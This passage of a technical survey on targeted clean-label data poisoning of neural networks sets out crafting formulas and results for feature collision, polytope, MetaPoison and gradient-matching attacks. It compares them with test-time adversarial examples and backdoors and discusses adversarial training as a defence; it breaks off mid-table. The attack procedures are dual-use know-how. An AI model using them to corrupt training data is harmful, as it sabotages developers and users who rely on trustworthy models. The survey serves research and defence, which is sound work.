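Here θ stands for the weights and x for the training picture's pixels. The bracket measures how the gradient of that picture's loss with respect to the weights changes with each pixel. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse converts the change in gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the total loss curves less. The first factor converts that into a change in the loss on the test picture. The derivation assumes a training loss with a single lowest point, which a deep network does not have, but the estimates remained useful in Koh and Liang's tests.

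An attacker can use the same formula to work out which way to change each pixel. Koh and Liang took a pretrained Inception network and retrained only its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. The retrained network classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of these 591, they repeatedly adjusted a single training picture and retrained the layer. This flipped the answer for 335 of them (57%). Altering two training pictures flipped 77% of the answers, and altering ten flipped all but one.

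Koh and Liang changed the training pictures so slightly that each altered picture rounded to the same 8-bit colour values as the original. The changes were therefore invisible, but saving the pictures as ordinary 8-bit image files would have undone the attack. In pixels, the change was less than 1% of a training picture's average distance from the centre of its class, whereas in the last layer's features it was about as large as the corresponding distance.

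In another test, Koh and Liang attacked 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once. Altering one training picture made the model misclassify 16 of them. That picture showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training example. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to become harder with more training data, because the attacks rely on directions in which the training pictures vary little.

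### Colliding with the target in feature space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, went straight for the gap between pixels and features. Their attacker starts with a target t, say a photograph of a fish, and an ordinary picture b from the class that the target should end up in, say a dog. The poison is the picture x that minimises

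‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives a picture's position in feature space. The first term shrinks as the poison approaches the fish in feature space, and the second shrinks as it approaches the dog in pixels. The number β sets the balance between them. Someone labelling the finished picture sees a dog and calls it a dog.

The attacker starts with x = b and alternates between two steps. The first moves the pixels a little in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's:

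x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

where λ is the step size. The second pulls the result back towards the dog:

x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average. If λβ is 0.25, for example, the new picture is 80% x̂ and 20% the original dog. The attacker needs to know the network that computes f, but not the victim's training data.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on the same dog-and-fish task, again retraining only the last layer. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and one added poison image, and it always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data.

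The new attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's, but the two attacks had different constraints. Koh and Liang altered an existing training picture, changing its colour values by less than the rounding error. The new attack still worked every time even when no colour value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, and a change of that size can survive in an ordinary image file.

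### How one poison turns the boundary

A two-dimensional feature space is enough to show the effect. In this example, one frog is at (−1, 0), one plane is at (1, 0), and training chooses the maximum-margin boundary, the line that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Without poison, the boundary is the vertical line x = 0. Its normal, the direction at right angles to it, is (1, 0), so a point's score is its first coordinate, and a positive score means "plane". The target, a plane at (0.5, 2), scores 0.5 and is classified correctly.

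Now the attacker adds a picture of a frog whose features collide with the target's, at (0.5, 2). On the line segment between the two frogs, the point closest to the plane image at (1, 0) is (−0.28, 0.96), at a distance of 1.6. The new boundary runs halfway between these two points, where the gap is widest, and its normal is (1.28, −0.96)/1.6 = (0.8, −0.6). It also passes through the origin, so a point (x, y) now scores 0.8x − 0.6y.

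| Point | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Frog at (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 |
| Plane at (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Poison at (0.5, 2), labelled frog | not in the data | −0.8 |
| Target plane at (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The normal has turned by about 37 degrees. The model classifies all three training points correctly, and it calls the target a frog.

This works because no other planes lie near the target. Suppose the training set also had planes at (0, 2) and (1, 2), with the poison halfway between them. Any straight line that has both planes on one side also has the poison on that side, so no line could fit all the labels.

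The dog-and-fish task rarely gives a target this kind of protection. The last layer had 2,048 weights, and the training set had 1,801 pictures, including the poison. With more weights than examples and no duplicate pictures, training can fit any set of labels, just as a line can split three points in a plane into any two groups unless the points lie in a row. Training was therefore certain to give the poison its label, and the target was right next to the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. When they added a third class, cats, the training set grew to 2,700 clean pictures, but the number of weights tripled to 6,144, and the attack still worked on all 100 targets they tried.

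### When every layer can change

If the victim trains all the layers, the features can change. In the example above, training could leave the boundary at x = 0 and change the earlier layers so that the poison's point moves from (0.5, 2) back towards the frog at (−1, 0). The target is a different picture, so its point can stay where it is.

Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they retrained every layer of a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10, with a plane as the target and one poisoned frog image. In feature space, the poison was almost at the same point as the target before retraining and among the other frogs afterwards, while the decision boundary hardly moved. Training on the poison with its correct label had repaired the flaw in the early layers that the poison exploited.

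To stop the network from separating the target and the poison, they blended a faint copy of the target into each frog picture before optimising it, typically at 30% opacity. They also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different picture. The network could then separate the target only by finding features that distinguished it from all of these varied pictures, each of which contained a faint copy of it. Often it did not find them, and the target's point moved in among the poisons while the boundary did not move.

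With 50 poisons, the attack caused a bird to be classified as a dog about 60% of the time. It caused planes to be classified as frogs 53% of the time for random targets and 70% of the time for the 50 planes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack needed all three of the optimisation, the variety of pictures and the faint copies, and the victim network still started from pretrained weights. A picture of a frog with 30% of a plane mixed into it is also arguably not clean, though Shafahi and colleagues judged that an unsuspecting labeller would usually let it through.

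### A training run inside every guess

Feature collision is a shortcut to what the attacker really wants, which is a low loss on the target with the wrong label after the victim has finished training. Written out in full, the attacker chooses pixel changes Δ to

minimise L(F(t, θ(Δ)), y_adv), where θ(Δ) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

F(x, θ) is the output of a network with weights θ, and y_adv is the label the attacker wants for the target. The attacker can alter only P of the N training pictures, and can change each colour value in them by at most ε. The attacker's problem is one of *bilevel optimisation*, meaning that the victim's training is nested inside it, as in the attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues.

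In the two-dimensional example, the inner problem has an exact answer. If the poison lies at (p, 2), the target's score after training is

(−1 − 2p) / √(4 + (p + 1)²)

This is 0.5 at p = −1, zero at p = −0.5 and −0.8 at p = 0.5. A p slightly above −0.5 is enough, so the attacker doesn't need a perfect collision.

A deep network has no such formula. Testing each guess at the poison would require a full training run, whose result also depends on random starting weights that the attacker can't know. Researchers therefore replaced the inner problem with something that takes less computation.

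### Surrounding the target

One alternative is to guarantee that the target is misclassified whatever boundary the victim learns. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) looked for poisons that work on a network the attacker has never seen. A poison that collides with the target in one network's feature space may not do so in another's. Forcing a collision in several networks at once constrains the picture so much that parts of the target start to show. In one of their examples, a fish became visible in pictures of hooks.

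Their solution was to surround the target with several poisons. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features:

f(t) = Σ cⱼf(xⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

A linear classifier's score for the target is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons, so if it classifies all the poisons as frogs, it must also classify the target as a frog. This is guaranteed only if the target lies within the shape spanned by the poisons, called a *convex polytope*. If the target lies outside it, some linear boundary separates the target from all the poisons.

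In the two-dimensional example, the target is at the midpoint of two poisons at (−0.7, 2) and (1.7, 2), 1.2 units from each. The left-hand poison would fail on its own, but any line that classifies both poisons as labelled also gives the target their label.

The attacker crafts the poisons by minimising the distance between f(t) and the weighted average, summed over several surrogate networks. In each of up to 4,000 rounds, the program finds the best weights cⱼ for each network, adjusts the pixels by one step, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. During crafting, Zhu and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random neurons, so that each round used slightly different networks.

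The attackers used 18 surrogate networks and put five poisoned ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500, trying to make the victim classify frogs as ships. When the victim retrained only the last layer, feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any network. The polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most networks, including some of a type that was not among the surrogates. When the victim trained every layer, the polytope attack almost always failed unless the poisons surrounded the target in several layers at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time on networks of the same types as the surrogates, but rarely on GoogLeNet, whose design was less similar to theirs.

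In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that the optimisation can stop once the target is just inside the polytope, so a slightly different feature space can leave it outside. They fixed every weight at 1/k for k poisons to bring the polytope's centre close to the target. This also removed the slowest part of the computation, and making ten poisons took seven minutes instead of 603. The average success rate rose by 7.44% when the victim retrained only the last layer and by 26.75% when it trained every layer.

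They also addressed the importer's problem that the customs office takes its own photograph of the camel. When they crafted the poisons around several photographs of the same object, the victim misclassified 49.56% of photographs that the attacker had not used, over 16% more than with a single photograph and the same number of poisons. The victim again retrained only the last layer.

### Looking two steps ahead

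The polytope guarantee does not cover changes in the features themselves. In *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), the attacker simulates only two steps of the victim's training. Starting from some weights θ₀, the program trains a surrogate on the poisoned data for two steps to get θ₂, then measures the loss on the target with the wrong label. It calculates how each pixel of the poisons affected that loss through both steps and adjusts the pixels to lower the loss.

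Huang and colleagues simulated only two steps of training, out of the many thousands in a real run, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues had simulated between 60 and 200 for their deep network. A long simulation follows one particular run, with its own starting weights and order of examples, and the victim's run will be different. Huang and colleagues instead spread their effort over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from nearly random to well trained. After each adjustment to the poisons, every surrogate trained a little further, and those that reached the end restarted from new random weights. The poisons therefore had to work at any stage of training and from any starting point.

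This was the first clean-label attack of its kind to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. With 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes, whereas feature collision never succeeded. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker knew, about 25 poisons were enough for the attack to succeed every time, without adding faint copies of the target to them. The attack changed pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255, plus a slight shift in colour.

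Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that doesn't reveal the design of the models it trains. With 250 poisoned examples, more than 15% of attempts succeeded.

No one designed the mechanism by hand, and in feature space the poisons lie neither close to the target nor among pictures of its class. This may help them get past filters that compare each picture with its neighbours there. The method can also serve other goals. In one test, altered pictures of birds stopped the network from recognising a particular bird, much as someone might submit altered photographs of themselves to avoid being identified later. This worked in every run, but the attack altered all the birds in the training set, which make up 10% of CIFAR-10.

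### Matching the target's gradient

Simulating even two training steps on 24 surrogates takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, started from an attack that correct labelling rules out, in which the attacker adds the target itself to the training data with the wrong label. The target's gradient would then push the weights towards the wrong answer at every step. They thought some correctly labelled pictures might push the weights in the same direction.

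Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g_p the sum of the gradients of the loss on the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Matching only their direction is easier than also matching their size, because gradients vary greatly in size during training.

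Gradient matching is closely related to the polytope. Suppose there are two classes and the victim trains only the last layer. The gradient for a picture labelled "frog" is a positive multiple of its feature vector with a 1 appended for the boundary's offset. The two gradients can line up perfectly only if f(t) is a weighted average of the poisons' features, which puts the target inside the polytope. But gradient matching uses the weights of every layer, so it doesn't depend on the features staying fixed.

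The attacker takes one trained network, keeps its weights fixed and adjusts the poisons for 250 steps. Geiping and colleagues did this from eight random starting points and kept the best result. They also applied random crops and flips to the poisons while crafting them. On CIFAR-10, poisons crafted without this step succeeded 100% of the time when the victim did not crop and flip its pictures, but 32.5% of the time when it did. Adding the step raised the second rate to 91.25%.

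"Witches' Brew" proves that if the training gradient stays less than 90 degrees from the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled target, and the victim's steps are small enough, each step of ordinary training also lowers that loss. It is hard to ensure that the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training, because the attacker aligns them for only one set of weights. In the paper's measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data it turned negative after an initial phase.

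On ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures, the attack took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimate that *MetaPoison* would have needed over 500 days. When they poisoned 0.05% of the pictures, with changes of at most 8 levels, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassified the target 80% of the time. They also attacked Cloud AutoML, poisoning 0.1% of the pictures with changes of up to 32 levels. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one.

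These percentages amount to a large share of one class, because all the poisons came from the class that the attacker wanted the model to assign to the target. Huang and colleagues point out that one class out of 1,000 equal ones makes up only 0.1% of a dataset. ImageNet has about 1,000 classes, so poisoning 0.05% of it means altering around half of the pictures in one class, and poisoning 0.1% means altering practically all of them. Someone who posts pictures online and waits for a scraper to collect them would rarely control so much of a class.

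### The same test for every attack

These success rates come from very different experiments. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced several of them and then changed one condition at a time. In conditions close to the originals, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. The rates fell to 51% and 19% when the victim's training used random flips and crops, and stochastic gradient descent instead of the original optimiser, Adam.

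Other changes to the experiments also affected the results. The original experiments had fine-tuned networks on some or all of the pictures used for pretraining, and had mostly used one or two pairs of classes. Both methods succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network of a different type from the attacker's. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, which suggests that attacks on physical objects would be unreliable. Some poisons also weren't clean, including an image labelled "cat" that was unrecognisable. With the poisoning rate fixed at 1%, success still varied with the size of the dataset, in no consistent direction, so comparing attacks by rate alone is misleading.

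They then tested the attacks under the same conditions, with random targets and changes of at most 8 levels. For fine-tuning, the victim retrained only the last layer, using pictures that had not been used in pretraining. The second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, has 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a known network | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning an unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning a known network | Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning an unknown network | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
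|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods are not a practical threat, but some recent ones should worry practitioners. The attacker's knowledge of the network makes the biggest difference. The bullseye attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 drops from 85% to 8.5% when the victim uses a pretrained network the attacker doesn't know.

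Geiping and colleagues replied by running the from-scratch CIFAR-10 test themselves. Poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and only 8% against VGG11. When they crafted the poisons on two networks of each type, the rates were 49% for ResNet-18, 38% for MobileNet-V2 and 35% for VGG11. An attacker can therefore make up for not knowing which network the victim uses, if it is one of a few likely candidates.

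Aghakhani and colleagues emphasised their bullseye attack's lead in fine-tuning and its 44% success rate on Tiny ImageNet with models trained from scratch, a setting they had not designed it for. With only 25 trials per attack, its lead of 11 successes to 8 on Tiny ImageNet could easily be chance. Their use of several photographs is a better reply to the criticism about flipped targets, though they tested it only with fine-tuning.

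### Newer tests on older networks

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) measured the attacks' success rates without a defence, as a baseline for evaluating one. They ran each attack 20 times on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a ResNet-18, allowing changes of between 8 and 22 levels. The bullseye attack succeeded in 95–100% of runs and feature collision in 15–35%, both against a pretrained network that the attacker knew. Gradient matching succeeded in 75–100% of runs against networks trained from scratch, where the attacker knew the type of network and the training procedure. On Tiny ImageNet, with a VGG-16 trained from scratch, the bullseye attack succeeded in 6 of 20 runs.

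The stronger attacks still work in 2026, but the experiments use network designs from 2014 and 2015. They do not cover transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, or the much larger datasets on which developers now pretrain them. The polytope guarantee does apply to any network whose features stay fixed while the victim trains a linear last layer, including a transformer used this way. But it only helps an attacker who can get the poisons to surround the target in the victim's feature space. Results on a ResNet-18 cannot show how often changes of 8 levels would achieve this in a large pretrained transformer.

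## How poisoning differs from adversarial perturbation at test time

The poisons in Section 3 look much like *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly to make a trained model err. In both cases the changes can be too small for a person to notice, and attackers find them by following gradients. Unlike an adversarial example, a poison changes the model itself. The two attacks therefore suit different attackers, even though they exploit many of the same features.

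### The two problems in formulas

Suppose an attacker wants a network to give the picture t the wrong label y_adv. As before, F(t, θ) is the output of a network with weights θ, and L is the loss. After training, θ is fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change δ to the picture itself that will

minimise L(F(t + δ, θ), y_adv), with no colour value changing by more than ε

A poisoner leaves t alone and faces the nested problem from Section 3, choosing changes Δ to the N training pictures to

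minimise L(F(t, θ(Δ)), y_adv), where θ(Δ) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

In the first problem θ is a constant. In the second it is the outcome of a training run that has not happened yet.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) uses the same step-by-step search for test-time attacks and poisoning, and only the gradient differs. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for a test-time attack, but the gradient for poisoning must also include how the trained weights change in response to the poisoned data, as in Koh and Liang's formula.

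The practical differences follow from the timing.

| | Test-time perturbation | Targeted clean-label poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training | Both |
| Access needed | The input, and the model or a surrogate | Some training data, and usually a surrogate | Some training data, and the later input |
| Is the test input altered? | Yes | No | Yes, by adding the trigger |
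| How long it lasts | Usually one input | Until someone retrains without the poisons | Until someone retrains without the poisons |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Low, if the attacker can see the answer and try again | A wait for the next training run | A wait, if the model did not learn the trigger |
| Uncertainty about the training run | None, if the attacker has the finished model | High: the final weights do not exist yet | Lower with false labels, which push most networks to learn the trigger |
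| Traces | The altered input, if anyone keeps it | Poisons in the dataset | Poisons, and inputs with the trigger |
| Remedy | A sturdier model, or screening of inputs | Removing the poisons and retraining | Removing the poisons and retraining, or screening for the trigger |

An attacker who cannot change the test input can sometimes still poison the training data. Suppose a shop wants a spam filter to block a rival's newsletters. The shop cannot alter the newsletters, because the rival writes and sends them. But it can use the word-adding method from Section 2 and fill junk mail with the rival's product names and favourite phrases. Once the filter retrains on that mail, those words will raise the newsletters' spam scores.

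Suppose a firm trains its spam filter once, on its own archive, and never updates it. A spammer can't change the training data but can freely reword a message until it gets through. Demontis and colleagues study a more restricted attacker, using Android malware. The attacker may add up to 30 features, such as permissions or web addresses, to a malicious app but may not remove any, because removing one could stop the malicious code from working.

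### Splitting the work between training and test

A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training process and the test inputs, but can then make simpler changes to each. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes all three attacks with one objective. The attacker may move the model's weights a limited distance from those of a clean model, and each target input a limited distance from the original. The objective describes a test-time attack if only the inputs can change, targeted poisoning if only the weights can change, and a backdoor if every input gets the same change and the same wrong label.

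Altering the input makes it look less like the original, and altering the model risks changing its answers on other inputs. Pang and colleagues found that accepting a little of one effect greatly reduces the other. On traffic signs, allowing a pixel change 5% as large as a purely test-time attack would need cut the side effects on other inputs by almost half compared with poisoning alone.

Poisoning and test-time perturbation can also succeed together when each would fail alone. On photographs of skin lesions, the researchers limited each attack to a fifth of what it needed to succeed alone. The model then assigned the wrong label a probability of about 0.25 under the test-time attack, about 0.4 under poisoning, and more than 0.8 under both.

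They explain this geometrically. For the poisoned model to misclassify an unaltered target, its decision boundary has to bulge far enough to reach the target, and every other input inside the bulge changes label too. If the target is altered so that it moves part of the way toward the boundary, the bulge can be shallower. They model the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere, whose volume in many dimensions shrinks very fast as its height decreases. In 99 dimensions, making a shallow cap 10% lower removes more than 99% of its volume. Real networks show a much weaker effect, but in the same direction.

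Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who can do more than upload pictures. The attacker retrains the model, mixing many copies of the current altered input into the training data, and then gives the model to the victim. The paper's figures therefore apply to a dishonest model supplier like the one in *BadNets*.

### A small shift in many places

A linear score shows why the same change can work in both attacks. Suppose the score is the sum of 100 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1, and a positive score means "cat". Individual pictures vary, but each input averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs. An average cat then scores 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, and an average dog scores −0.2.

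At test time, an attacker lowers every input of an average cat by 0.05. The score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, to −0.3, and the model labels the cat a dog. Each input changes only slightly, but all 100 changes lower the score.

A poisoner can apply the same shift to the training data by lowering every input by 0.05 in the pictures labelled "cat" and raising it by 0.05 in those labelled "dog". The labels are still correct, but each input now averages −0.03 for cats and +0.03 for dogs, so training gives it a negative weight. If the new weights are −0.1, the poisoned cats score 0.3 on average, and training appears to have gone well. An average unaltered cat scores −0.2, so the model labels it a dog.

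### Mislabelled pictures that teach the right answer

The linear example works only because the weak inputs carry real information about cats and dogs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the patterns that fool deep networks also carry real information, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Until then this was an open question, and many researchers had treated adversarial examples as glitches that better training might remove.

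For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. They call it *robust* if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every x. The 100 inputs in the example are useful, with an average of 0.02, but not robust, because a shift of 0.05 lowers the average to −0.03.

To find out whether such features matter in practice, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

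1. They trained an ordinary classifier on normal pictures.
2. For each picture, say of a dog, they chose another class, say "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly, in the direction that lowered the classifier's loss for "cat", until it labelled the picture a cat.
4. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat".

A person looking at the altered picture sees a dog with the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 the changes came to a little over 2 levels out of 255 per colour value. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new classes at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

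In a harder version, all pictures from a given class got the same new label, so every picture that looked like a dog was labeled "cat". A network that relied on shape would fit this training set perfectly and then get nearly every normal picture wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. It must have learned the faint cat patterns in the altered dog pictures, and those patterns must also occur in pictures of real cats.

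They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features that a perturbation-resistant network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was fairly accurate and much harder to fool. Vulnerability at test time therefore depends partly on the training data, which a poisoner can alter.

### What the critics found

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of a set of responses published in the journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh (2019) pointed out that when the new labels are random, a small change could also add a faint trace of an ordinary, visible feature of the new class. Goh calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. This objection mostly does not apply to the version with fixed label swaps, because its visible features point strongly to the wrong class and a faint trace cannot reverse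 that.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any pictures. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, had it label the training pictures, and kept just the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test set. In Wallace's view, the labels pass on what the first network had learned, which is called *distillation*, and the perturbations are not needed. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this restates their own explanation, because a mistaken label can teach something useful only if it reflects a feature that also works on normal pictures.

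Nakkiran (2019) responded in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* with adversarial examples designed to fool one network while ten others still classified them correctly. They fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas examples made by the standard method fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-swap experiment with them, the new network got only 2.5% of normal pictures right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes with their wrong labels. So some adversarial examples are glitches of a single network, and another network can learn nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

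Even the standard method gave Nakkiran mixed results. Under one limit on the size of the changes, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the faint patterns (40.4% against 23.7%), and under another it followed the patterns more often (33.2% against 27.3%). Engstrom and colleagues report that the networks in their experiment relied more on the faint patterns. Which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on the size and type of the changes.

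Nakkiran also showed that bad training data can create vulnerability at test time. The task was to tell nearly all-black pictures from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, pixel changes of 0.01 were enough to change its prediction on almost every test picture.

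Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Distill*'s contributors mostly asked whether the cause lies in the data or in faulty training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Salvatore and others, cited in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), recently proposed that the inputs a network confidently assigns to a concept vary in far more directions than the things people would include. This resembles the overly permissive definitions in Section 1. A poisoner needs to know whether other networks will learn the same pattern. The experiments of Ilyas and Nakkiran agree that new networks can learn from patterns that fool many networks, but not from patterns peculiar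 to one.

### Adversarial examples as poison

Nakkiran noticed that the fixed-swap experiment, where dogs with faint cat patterns and the label "cat" teach a network to recognise normal cats, contains a poisoning attack. Class names are arbitrary, so the same pictures with their correct label, "dog", should teach a network to call normal cats dogs. Based on the original figures, the network would make this kind of swap 43.7% of the time, even though every training label would be correct.

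In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained one network on clean data, kept its weights fixed, and altered every training picture over 250 steps to raise that network's loss. Because the weights were fixed, they only had to solve the test-time problem, which is much easier than the nested problem of poisoning. The victim then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures with their correct labels. With changes of at most 8 levels, a ResNet-18's accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 94.56% to 6.25%. Four other types of network scored between 6% and 11%. Random noise of the same size only reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 90.52%.

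An accuracy below 10% is worse than guessing, so the networks had learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues traced it with several tests:

- The victim network classified 99.99% of the poisoned training pictures correctly, but only 6.16% of the same pictures in their original form. To this network, the clean pictures were the adversarial examples, as in the linear example.
- When the researchers altered all dogs towards "cat", the network later labelled normal cats as dogs.
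- When they gave the poisons the labels that the first network assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.
- Pictures of house numbers, labelled by the same first network, did not teach CIFAR-10's classes comparably well. This counts against the idea that the labels alone pass on everything.

On ImageNet, perturbations that only raised the loss cut accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while perturbations that pushed each class towards one fixed other class cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the first method pushes images into only a few classes, so the perturbations do not help the network tell the true classes apart and it ignores them.

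The attack works only when almost the whole dataset is poisoned. When half of the CIFAR-10 pictures were clean, the network reached 92.20% accuracy, almost the same as the 92.48% it reached when trained on the clean half alone. With only 10% clean pictures, it reached 85.34%, slightly more than when it trained on those clean pictures alone. The method therefore suits an owner who alters every picture before publishing it, as with "unlearnable examples", but not someone who contributes a few pictures to a large collection.

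Halder and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why general damage takes so much poison. Let p be the poisoning rate, H the Hessian of the clean training loss, and g the difference between the loss gradients on poisoned and clean data. For small p, the trained weights move by about

−p · H⁻¹g

Clean training brings the average loss to a minimum, where it is flat. If poisoning a small fraction p of the training data moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to p, the average loss therefore rises only in proportion to p². Poisoning 1% of the data then raises the average loss a hundredth as much as poisoning 10%. The loss on a single target is generally not at its minimum, so the same change in parameters can raise it in proportion to p. Targeted attacks therefore have an advantage when the attacker controls little of the data.

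The formula assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the amount of poison. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage grew as a non-integer power of p, which a smooth theory cannot produce. They suggest that rare but important examples are responsible. The fitted power also changed with model size and training time, so figures from small models may not apply to large ones.

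### Why both attacks carry over to other models

Ilyas and colleagues expected adversarial examples to transfer between networks that learn similar fragile features, and their tests supported this. They made the mislabelled dataset with a ResNet-50 and trained five types of network on it. The types that learned most from it were also fooled most often by a ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Demontis and colleagues had already worked out a more general account, which covers both attacks. Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and g the same gradient for the victim. If the attacker moves the input a short distance ε along ĝ, the victim's loss rises by about

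ε · ‖g‖ · cos(angle between ĝ and g)

The attack therefore transfers well if the victim is sensitive to small changes, which makes ‖g‖ large, and if the two models are sensitive to the same changes, which brings the cosine close to 1. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker had trained it on a different sample. If it varies a lot, the attack may rely on quirks of that one surrogate. The same formula holds for poisoning if g and ĝ measure how changes to the poison affect the trained model's loss on clean data.

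The experiments covered handwritten digits, malware and faces. Victims trained with strong *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the weights small, were less vulnerable to both attacks than weakly regularised versions of the same model. For test-time attacks, simple and strongly regularised surrogates worked best on average, even when trained on a fifth of the data. For poisoning, the best surrogate was usually about as strongly regularised as the victim, so a poisoner benefits more from knowing how the victim is trained.

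These poisoning tests used a few hundred training examples, and the poisons were meant to cause general damage. Neural networks were attacked but not used as surrogates to make the poisons, and they resisted many of those made on simple linear models. The formula explains the transfer results in Section 3 only in outline, because those attacks were aimed at single targets in deep networks.

### Training against small perturbations

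If both attacks exploit fragile features, a defence that stops a network from using those features might work against both. The standard defence of this kind is *adversarial training*, which at each step finds the small change to each training picture that most raises the network's current loss, then trains the network on the changed picture with its correct label. These changes keep being updated to counter whatever the network has learned, whereas a poison's perturbations are fixed, so a network can learn them as a clue to the label.

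Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that this protects against poisons made by small changes. If the poisoner moved each picture by at most ε, then the original lies within ε of the poisoned copy. A network that is right about everything within ε of the copy is therefore right about the original too. In terms of average loss,

loss on the original data ≤ worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data

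and adversarial training pushes down the right-hand side. Their tests on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-18 and changes of at most 8 levels to every training picture.

| Training method | Clean data | Changed towards another class | Changed to look more typical of its own class | One random pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
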